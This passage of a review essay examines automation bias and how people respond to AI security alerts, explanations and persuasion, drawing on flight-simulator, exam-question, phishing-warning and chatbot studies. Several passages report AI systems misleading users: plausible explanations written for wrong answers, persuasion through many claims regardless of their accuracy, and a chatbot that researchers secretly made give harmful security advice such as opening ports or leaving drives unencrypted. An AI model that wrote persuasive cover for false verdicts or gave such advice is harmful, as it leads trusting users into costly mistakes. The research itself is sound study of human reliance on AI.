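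In the nuclear study, 61 students were in charge of a reactor that might be overheating. They chose to shut it down in about two-thirds of cases, whether the recommendation came from the computer or from the gauges. The preference for shutting down was stronger when wrongly keeping the reactor running could release radioactivity. Across both studies, students showed no overall preference for the computer.

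Skitka described this as an action bias, but much of it may be ordinary prudence. Stopping a car in a safe street takes the driver perhaps an hour, while driving on without oil pressure can destroy the engine. Under the rule for acting in the last section, even a small chance of a real fault would justify stopping. The students had no figures for the possible losses, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they acted too readily or had roughly estimated those losses.

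A preference for action doesn't explain all the errors in the simulated flights either. Students had learned to press a reset button when three gauges went into the red together. Some pressed a different button because the aid recommended it, even though pressing reset would also have been taking action.

Security alerts nearly always recommend doing something, and the loss they warn of is easier to picture than the downside of the remedy. The laptop user can easily imagine a stranger reading private messages but may not think about the photographs until after the wipe. If the pattern in Skitka's scenarios carries over, people will follow a doubtful alert most readily when the recommended step seems to have little downside. That is sensible for changing a password, but dangerous when they have overlooked a serious downside.

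### A second person, a reminder and a lesson about bias

If people follow false alerts because they do not check them, a second person or a reminder to check might help. Skitka tested both on 144 students, who worked in the same simulator either alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
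|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the students who had been taught about both kinds of error followed significantly fewer wrong instructions, about a third fewer than students with ordinary training. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did the word "Verify". Students who were ordered to check did not do significantly better than those who were allowed to check.

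That was the most encouraging result of the five studies, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They took the test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month. The lesson also did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 across all the groups. One likely reason is that when the aid fails to mention an event, there is no wrong instruction to remind people of the lesson.

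It is less surprising that the second person failed when you consider that the "co-pilot" had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, while helping to watch the gauges. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. In one experiment Skitka cites, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. So a relative who glances at the same alert while cooking dinner is not much of a safeguard. We can infer less from these results about someone who gives the alert their full attention or has other evidence.

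The word "Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt. The small print under a chatbot's answers that advises users to check important information has the same weakness.

The European Union's main law on AI nevertheless relies partly on awareness, and it mentions automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. Skitka's training result gives this approach some support, but it also suggests that awareness will leave a large share of the errors in place, particularly errors of omission.

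### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey offered a broader explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They connected automation bias with complacency, which in this field means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working, and argued that both depend on attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine handles and more to the rest. This usually works well, and the habit seems safer the longer the machine runs without failing.

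People can also look straight at a gauge without paying enough attention to take in what it shows, a possibility that lies between the two explanations Skitka compared. In that case, we could not tell from a record of their eye movements whether they had checked the gauge.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's finding that training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. If the aid in the 80-student experiment had freed students' attention for other jobs, they should have kept the target centred better than the students without an aid, but there was no significant difference. Both groups also found the experiment equally hard. Perhaps the students with the aid relaxed, or used the spare attention to watch for messages.

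Time pressure may make people check less. Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots who saw conflicting information took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often. When the experimenters pressed them for a quick diagnosis, however, the pilots searched less thoroughly and were less accurate. Other research has been less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. This uncertainty matters for security advice because many alerts tell people to act at once.

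### Recent evidence

Recent reviews generally agree that the bias persists with newer kinds of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. Raees and Papangelis cite a review by Romeo and colleagues that highlights expertise, knowledge of AI and explanations as other influences.

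Some of the agreement comes from a looser definition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, treats automation bias as any tendency to rely too much on an AI system. Using that definition, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) says automation bias has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. In the original definition, people use the automated cue *instead of* other information. Someone who follows bad advice because they had no other information has relied on it too much, but has not made the pilots' mistake.

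*Stuck on Suggestions* uses a much stricter measure from an earlier medical review, which counts only cases where a person gives up a correct judgment for the system's wrong one. This separates the system's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. The measure also excludes the laptop user, who had no opinion about the program before asking.

Not every study finds the bias. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The not-looking explanation would predict this result, because the contrary evidence was part of the description, as in Skitka's scenarios. The result also raises the possibility that some of what researchers call automation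 bias is a readiness to take advice from anyone who seems to know.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that people were misled on 1.7% of opportunities and wrongly passed up the AI's help on 3.9%. The paper also cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance, though context mattered a good deal. The 1.7% is hard to compare with Skitka's 65% because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. Still, if people generally tended to defer to machines, we would expect them to be misled more often than they wrongly refused help.

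Automation bias seems to be real but heavily dependent on the situation. It was strongest when people were busy, the automation was nearly always right, and they had to take extra steps to see that it was wrong. It was weak or absent when someone had already laid out the evidence for them.

### How much of this applies at home

Checking an alert was much easier in the experiments with gauges than it is for home users. A student who looked at the right instrument could see at once that the aid was wrong. Home users have no instrument that shows whether a program is spyware. The closest thing they have is an antivirus scan, which is sometimes wrong too.

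If the user cannot find any other evidence, following the alert may be a reasonable bet rather than a mistake, depending on the harm that would come from following a false alert or ignoring a real one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on people and reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Most home users cannot easily check a claim about spyware.

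Lee and See's point about confidence in one's own judgement also applies here. Pilots followed the message even though they know a great deal about engines, and most home users know far less about spyware.

In other ways the home user is better placed than the students, who had to track a target, watch several gauges and respond to an event about every 40 seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a strange program has chosen to think about it and can usually spend an hour considering the answer. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict less automation bias in that case than in a cockpit. The account applies better to a browser warning, which interrupts someone doing something else. It applies best to an antivirus program running in the background, because after months without an alert the user may stop looking for signs of trouble.

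Whether a check is worth making also depends on what it could save. Let v be the predictive value of the alert, C the cost of acting needlessly and k the cost of checking. If the user would otherwise act, and the check would expose any false alert, checking is worthwhile when

k < (1 − v)C

The aid's instructions to the students were right about 94% of the time, and a mistake meant pressing one wrong button, so checking may hardly have been worth even a glance away from the moving target. Some of what looks like bias in that experiment could be a reasonable choice not to check. That doesn't excuse the pilots, because shutting down a healthy engine is serious and checking the other indicators takes seconds. With a predictive value of 16% and $2,000 at stake, a check that settled the question would be worth up to almost $1,700 to the laptop user.

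The 65% from Skitka's experiment therefore does not estimate how often home users will obey a false alert. The weak link between stated trust and behaviour is more likely to apply to home users, since Patton found it across many studies. The evidence that could show that an alert about the laptop is false is also farther away than a gauge, and the user has to know it exists before deciding whether to look.

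## How explanations persuade whether or not the alert is true

The chatbot told the laptop user that its reason for the verdict was that the program starts with the computer and connects to the internet. The user cannot easily check the verdict, and people who cannot check a claim tend to judge whether the explanation sounds convincing instead. But an explanation can be clear, detailed and even true without making the alert much more likely to be correct.

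### A true reason can prove very little

Both of the chatbot's statements, that the program starts with the computer and that it connects to the internet, could also be true of a printer utility. Suppose that 5% of the unfamiliar programs people ask about are spyware, and that 90% of spyware does both things, as do 60% of harmless programs. Among 1,000 programs, 45 of the 50 pieces of spyware would do both, but so would 570 of the 950 harmless programs. Only 45 of those 615 programs, or about 7%, would be spyware. Confirming both statements would therefore raise the probability that a program is spyware from 5% to only about 7%.

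The strength of a reason depends on how much more common it is among threats than among harmless things:

odds after = odds before × (share of threats that fit / share of harmless things that fit)

Here the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Suppose instead that the program sends screenshots to an unknown address, which 30% of spyware does but only 0.1% of harmless programs do. The ratio is then 300, and the probability that the program is spyware rises from 5% to 94%. Most readers don't know how many harmless programs fit a description, and explanations seldom include that number.

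A language model can also write a plausible reason for a wrong verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how people use AI answers. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who tested chatbots' security advice.) For the experiment, ChatGPT wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The researchers think models explain themselves by default because people prefer longer answers and developers train models on those preferences.

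Readers may also take an explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer, which it need not be. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its replies this way, at least in part. In the laptop case, the chatbot never examined the laptop, so "it starts with the computer" may only describe how spyware usually behaves, even though it sounds like an observation.

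### Explanations of exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably could not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

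Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, the model's "reasoning trace" (the text it produces before answering), or a summary of the trace.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
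|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a different measure, but it can be calculated from the first. People who saw an argument for the answer accepted 66 of every 100 answers, and 43.9% of those, or 29, were wrong. Since 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 54% for people who saw no explanation and 47% for those who saw both sides.

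False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 90% of its answers had been right, and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers had stayed the same, false trust in the argument-for group would have been about 8%.

According to the paper's summary, one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuaded people without informing them, and only the two-sided explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The results in the table are more mixed. The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by much more. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it implies that people learned something useful from the explanations. The reasoning trace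 also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided explanation did. In both cases, they accepted right answers at a rate 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones.

The groups were also small. Each made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 58% and 54% is about four judgments. By a rough calculation, even the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided groups could be due to chance.

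The people most like the laptop user are those who said they could not solve a problem. With a one-sided argument, they judged 51% of the answers correctly, about the same as guessing. They judged 47% correctly with no explanation and 57% with arguments for both sides.

People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted far more of the answers (87%, compared with 36% when they did not) but judged fewer correctly (56%, compared with 67%).

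None of the problems was about security. Participants also knew they were being paid to spot mistakes, while someone who asks a chatbot about spyware is looking for help and may be less suspicious. Experiments with explanations in phishing warnings are a closer test.

### What arguing both sides would cost

A two-sided alert would probably lead people to ignore some real threats, since participants who saw both sides accepted fewer correct answers than those who saw only the supporting argument. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the alert recommends.

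Suppose people respond to security alerts as these participants responded to exam answers. The invented adviser from earlier raises 590 alerts, of which 95 are true.

| | One-sided | Two-sided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts followed, of 95 | 70 | 64 | 6 fewer |
| False alerts followed, of 495 | 287 | 232 | 55 fewer |

If the alerts recommend wiping a laptop, the two-sided version saves $110,000 at the earlier prices by avoiding 55 needless wipes, and costs $18,000 because people ignore six more threats. If they recommend changing a password, it saves $275 and costs $3,000. An adviser should therefore give the case against its own alert when it recommends something drastic, but doing so may be harmful when the precaution is cheap.

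The quality of the opposing case matters too. In one example from the study, the AI's answer was right, and the argument against it mostly listed mistakes someone might make in the calculation. For the laptop user, the equivalent would be "this assessment could be mistaken", which is true of every alert. It would be much more useful to say "Some printer manufacturers install a program like this, so check whether you own one of their printers".

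### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented AI system called Theta, and half the replies were wrong. Each reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

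| Included in the reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and links, most of the benefit of the links disappeared.

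Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. People would often have guessed the wrong answer anyway, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

Reading the sources probably does not explain why links work, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Overall, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time when they could. When the answer shown was wrong, those who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually ended up with the wrong answer.

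All the links were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information. This matters because some people treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 participants said they had rejected some of Theta's answers because they lacked links. Someone with that habit might trust a false alert more if it cited an irrelevant page about spyware. For the laptop user, a good source would be the printer manufacturer's page about the program.

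People also often agreed with Theta when its explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with Theta 70% of the time across the three wrong explanations that contradicted themselves, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong ones. Most people either didn't notice the contradictions or weren't put off by them.

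### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate, from a language model's explanation alone, the probability that its answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy.

Participants were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they had given the right one the higher probability about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

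The team then varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure just described was 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure the answer is B", which is not a reliable difference. So if the chatbot expanded its two reasons into four paragraphs about spyware, the laptop user might believe the alert more without judging it any better.

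People rated answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct. Among cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the truth. In the multiple-choice questions, though, this did not improve the answers people finally chose. They generally knew too little to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

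Doubt should be more useful to the laptop user, because they do not have to come up with another answer. If they are no longer sure that a program is spyware, they can copy the photographs to another drive, ask someone else, or wait until tomorrow.

The models in this study were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Newer models are more accurate, so high confidence in them will more often be justified, but readers may be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

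### Which wrong explanations people trusted

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined how much people trust an AI's wrong answers when the explanations are deliberately made persuasive. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The researchers defined the "trust miscalibration gap" as average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations minus average trust in right answers with ordinary ones. A gap near zero means that people trusted both about equally.

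In about 65% of ratings, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When people relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie probably understates readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who noticed a mistake in an explanation because they knew the subject may have given their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, which would remove that rating from the comparison. Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand.

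How much people trusted wrong answers relative to right ones depended on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in business and in medicine and biology (5.10 for wrong answers, 4.76 for right ones). In mathematics, history and law, they trusted wrong answers about a point less. "Is this program spyware?" seems closer to the medical questions, because the answer depends on specialist facts that most readers cannot work out.

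The most trusted explanations resembled expert writing. They tended to have a neutral tone and cite research or statistics, while flattery and sympathy were generally less effective. A calm false alert that cites a statistic may therefore be more convincing than an alarming one, so people may not be able to recognise false alerts by an alarming style.

Young people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, trust was only 0.14 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with 1.07 points lower among the small group aged 65 and over. The researchers also describe people who trusted AI strongly from the start as especially vulnerable. By the study's own measure, however, these people told the two kinds of answer apart quite well, with average trust of 4.61 for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones. They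 trusted both kinds more than other participants did, but the difference was larger for right answers.

The study recorded ratings rather than actions, and a rating of 4.5 out of 7 does not reveal whether someone would wipe a laptop.

### Persuasion in politics and fundraising

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people persuade in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, people who had earned a £1 bonus could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

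The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also cut the checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

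Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of .05). This agrees with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment, although the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the replies.

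Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it is little help to someone who wipes a laptop the same evening they receive an alert.

Two recent papers give good reason to doubt that such results carry over to ordinary political life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. Because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to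 democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world.

This reassurance applies less well to security advice. The laptop user raises the subject, asks for a verdict and reads the reply closely, so the chatbot already has their attention. People may resist a new argument about taxes because they already have a settled view, but few have one about an unfamiliar program.

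A warning also calls for action soon, often before the reader has spoken to anyone else. If the laptop user wipes the machine, they delete the program that could have shown the alert to be false. A warning is also about a possible loss, and fear-based wording may change people's responses in ways a quiz cannot show.

Other differences help the user. Whether a program is spyware is a question of fact, which the manufacturer may be able to answer. Wiping a laptop also takes at least a day, whereas changing your mind about a policy takes no work, so the user has a motive to look for a flaw in the argument.

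### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can also help people reject wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. Many will accept the answer if checking the explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, but more people should be willing to check if the explanation makes checking much easier than solving.

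They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some cases it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path.

In the first experiment, highlighting the path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. In later experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, is much easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more money, which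 suggests that they may take more care over an alert if they can see the consequences of a mistake.

This fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when the effort it takes is less than (1 − v)C, where v is the probability that the alert is true and C is the loss from acting needlessly. A good explanation makes checking easier. The difficulty of checking may also explain some of the disappointing results elsewhere. The explanations of exam answers set out steps that an expert could have checked, but for many participants checking them was probably as hard as solving the problem.

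A maze is an unusually favourable case because the highlighted path contains everything the user needs to see that the suggested exit is wrong. But if the explanation for a spyware alert is "It starts with the computer and connects to the internet", the user could check both statements in a few minutes, find that they were true, and still not know whether to wipe the laptop.

A more useful reply would direct the user to evidence that could contradict the alert, such as the manufacturer's digital signature, and explain how to find it in the file's properties. A valid signature would be strong evidence against the alert, though not proof, because attackers sometimes steal signing keys. A missing signature would make the alert more believable, though some harmless programs are unsigned. The check would take a minute or two and require no knowledge of how spyware works.

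## What users did when AI security warnings and advice were wrong

Few experiments have tested how people respond to wrong security advice. In those that have, participants mostly followed it, as others did in flight simulators and quizzes. In one experiment, they obeyed at least 85% of false warnings about an email link. In another, three-quarters of the people who had correctly suspected a dangerous text message dropped their suspicion when an AI called it safe. Neither mistake had consequences for the participants, so it is harder to predict what the laptop user would do when told to wipe the machine.

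### A false warning about a genuine email

Software filters out a lot of unwanted email, but *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (2025) points out that users still play a critical role in identifying it. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* that most email systems deliver messages that look only somewhat suspicious, add a warning, and leave the decision to the user. Users therefore often see warnings on the messages that the software classified with the least confidence.

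The team told participants that they were trying out a new email program. Each person read the inbox of an imaginary employee called Alice and tried the links in it. Of the 14 emails, 12 were genuine and two imitated phishing. A warning appeared when participants clicked the link in either phishing email or in one of the genuine emails, where it was a false alert. The 750 participants included 150 from an earlier study with the same procedure.

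Each warning said that the link might be dangerous and gave a short explanation, followed by a prominent button for going back to the email and a less prominent link for continuing. Experts wrote the explanations that 150 people saw. The other 600 saw explanations in one of two styles, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3, two language models now well out of date. "Feature-based" explanations named a suspicious sign, such as an Amazon link with an address ending in ".com.cz". "Counterfactual" explanations described what would have made the email look safe, such as a link whose wording matched the address it led to.

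Cau and colleagues counted how often people continued to the site after a warning. They wanted a low figure for true alerts and a higher one for the false alert, because continuing past a false alert suggests that people recognised the mistake. The table instead shows the share of warnings that people obeyed by not continuing.

| Explanation | True alerts obeyed | False alerts obeyed |
|---|---|---|
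| Feature-based, both models | 89.0% | 85.9% |
| Feature-based, Llama only | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Counterfactual, both models | 88.0% | 90.0% |

With the experts' explanations, people followed 90.2% of the false alerts. As a group, the participants behaved much like Anna, the invented user who follows true and false alerts equally often. They followed true alerts only three percentage points more often than false ones when given feature-based explanations, and two points less often when given counterfactual ones.

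With counterfactual explanations, only 10.00% of people continued past the false alert, compared with 14.06% with feature-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations therefore did worse by the researchers' own criterion, although according to the paper's abstract they reduced false positives. A difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if both styles worked equally well (p = 0.288), so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either style for false alerts.

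The explanation of the false alert was also true. The link in the genuine email displayed words such as "click here" instead of the address it led to. Plenty of honest emails do the same, so this is as weak a reason for suspicion as the ones the chatbot gave about the printer utility. The researchers had checked all the explanations for invented claims, so the verdict was the only untrue part of the false alert that people obeyed.

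The team excluded two of the 13 models it considered, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they did not produce an explanation for the false alert. That made sense for an experiment that needed a false alert. But if the models failed because the email looked genuine, a real email system could treat such a failure as a reason to check the alert before showing it to anyone.

People who continued past a warning often said they thought it was a false alarm. But they were about as likely to continue after a true alert as after a false one, and there were twice as many true alerts, so many of the warnings they thought were false must have been about actual phishing emails. In the groups with counterfactual explanations, people who found such warnings familiar were more likely to continue after both true and false alerts. This suggests they were more willing to override warnings in general,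 rather than better at spotting false ones.

Under the rule for acting, however, participants could sensibly obey the false alert even if they thought it was probably wrong, because they had no use for the page behind the link and lost almost nothing by going back. Someone at home might lose more if they were waiting for that email about a bill or a job, but even then they could often type the company's address into the browser instead of using the link.

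### A dangerous text message that the AI called safe

In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite error with SmishX, a text-message checker. SmishX follows any link to its final destination, looks up the history of the website's address, takes a screenshot of the page, and searches for the official site of any company the message mentions. GPT-4o then judges the message and writes an explanation of up to four sentences with advice on what to do.

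In the main experiment, 125 people judged ten messages, half of them phishing, before and after reading SmishX's reply. SmishX was right about all ten. A separate group of 50 people judged the same ten messages plus a phishing message that SmishX wrongly called legitimate.

At first, 24 of the 50 correctly thought the extra message was phishing. After reading the explanation, 18 of them changed their answer to legitimate. Of the six who didn't, two distrusted the odd wording, two distrusted the shortened link, one did not recognise the service, and one gave no specific reason.

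Some willingness to drop a suspicion is useful, because people's suspicions were often wrong. In the main experiment, they initially took legitimate messages for phishing in about 254 of 625 judgments. After SmishX correctly told them the messages were legitimate, that number fell to 72, a drop of about 72%. When SmishX was wrong, a similar share of people, 75%, dropped a correct suspicion. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the 75% comes from 24 people and a single message, and the 72% is a net figure that could include some changes in the other direction. Still, the comparison gives no sign that people resisted wrong reassurance more than correct reassurance.

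Participants could press a button under each explanation to open a longer report with more of the evidence, including the screenshot if there was a link. In the main experiment, 97 of the 125 people never pressed the button, although 85 said they wanted the report to remain available.

Wang and colleagues tested only a missed threat because they thought this was the kind of error that harms users. That is a fair assumption for most text messages, since users usually respond to a false alert by ignoring the message. But when an adviser recommends wiping laptops, a false alert can also harm users.

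They also suggest that the software say it has not found enough evidence to decide, rather than calling a message legitimate. It could also advise the user to go through the company's official website or app, which would be a safe option even if the software had missed something. The team did not test this wording, and users who want a verdict might find it unsatisfying.

### Comparing false alerts with missed threats

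The email and text-message experiments differ too much to show which kind of error people resist better. Chen, Mishler and Hu (2018) compared the two kinds directly in *Conveying automation reliability and automation error type*. They recruited 510 people online to sort 20 emails into phishing and legitimate, with an automated detector's recommendation for each. The detector was right 60% or 90% of the time. Its errors were all false alerts for some participants and all missed threats for others. The researchers conveyed its reliability by stating the percentage or giving immediate feedback.

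Users can have good reason to treat two detectors quite differently even when their overall accuracy is the same. Suppose half of the 20 emails were phishing and the detector classified 12 of the 20 correctly.

| | All errors are false alerts | All errors are missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged as phishing | 18 | 2 |
| Flagged emails that really are phishing | 10 (56%) | 2 (100%) |
| Emails described as legitimate | 2 | 18 |
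| Of these, emails that really are legitimate | 2 (100%) | 10 (56%) |

A well-calibrated user would doubt the alerts in the left-hand column and the reassurance in the right-hand one. Someone who knew only that the detector was "60% accurate" could not tell which to doubt. This may partly explain why stating the percentage alone did not make people's decisions more accurate. Their decisions did become more accurate when they received feedback or when the detector was more reliable.

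People agreed with the detector less often when its errors were false alerts than when they were missed threats. They agreed too often with the 60% detector that missed threats, more so than with any other, though feedback reduced this. Perhaps an alert makes people look at an email more closely and notice that it seems normal, while reassurance gives them no reason to look. Similarly, Skitka's lesson about automation bias did not reduce omission errors.

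Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as agreement, a closer match than Patton found on average. A questionnaire may work better when people have just used one detector for one task than when they describe their attitude to automation in general.

People agreed with false alerts less often in Chen and colleagues' study than in the email experiment, where they obeyed nearly all of them. The number of false alerts may partly explain the difference, because people tend to lose trust as such errors accumulate. Participants in the email experiment saw at most one, while some of Chen and colleagues' participants saw eight. The decisions also differed. Someone who thinks a warning is probably wrong will label the email legitimate, but may still decide not to click the link. Labels are therefore better evidence of what people believe than clicks, which better show what people will risk.

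Chen and colleagues concluded that if an unreliable system has to make one kind of error, false alerts are preferable to missed threats. That advice is reasonable when people are sorting emails and every mistake counts the same, but not when an adviser recommends drastic action such as wiping a laptop. In that case, the strictest of the three detector settings compared earlier was by far the cheapest.

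### Bad instructions that people carried out

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed people changing settings on a computer rather than sorting messages. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, set up a Windows computer for an imaginary job working from home. They had five tasks and a chatbot to consult, and they believed the study was testing how useful the chatbot was.

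The chatbot generally gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave harmful advice. They varied the order of the tasks so that about six people received bad advice on each topic.

Eight people carried out all the bad advice, four carried out some of it, and three carried out none. The researchers also report that people completed 16 of the 30 tasks using the bad advice. These counts are not quite consistent, because the first eight people, with two tasks each, would account for all 16, leaving none for the four who carried out some of the advice. The total of 16 may leave out tasks that people began but did not finish.

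After each task, people rated how trustworthy the instructions were. Responses varied a good deal by topic.

| Topic | Bad advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open extra ports (entry points for network traffic) | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Choose a very short one | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
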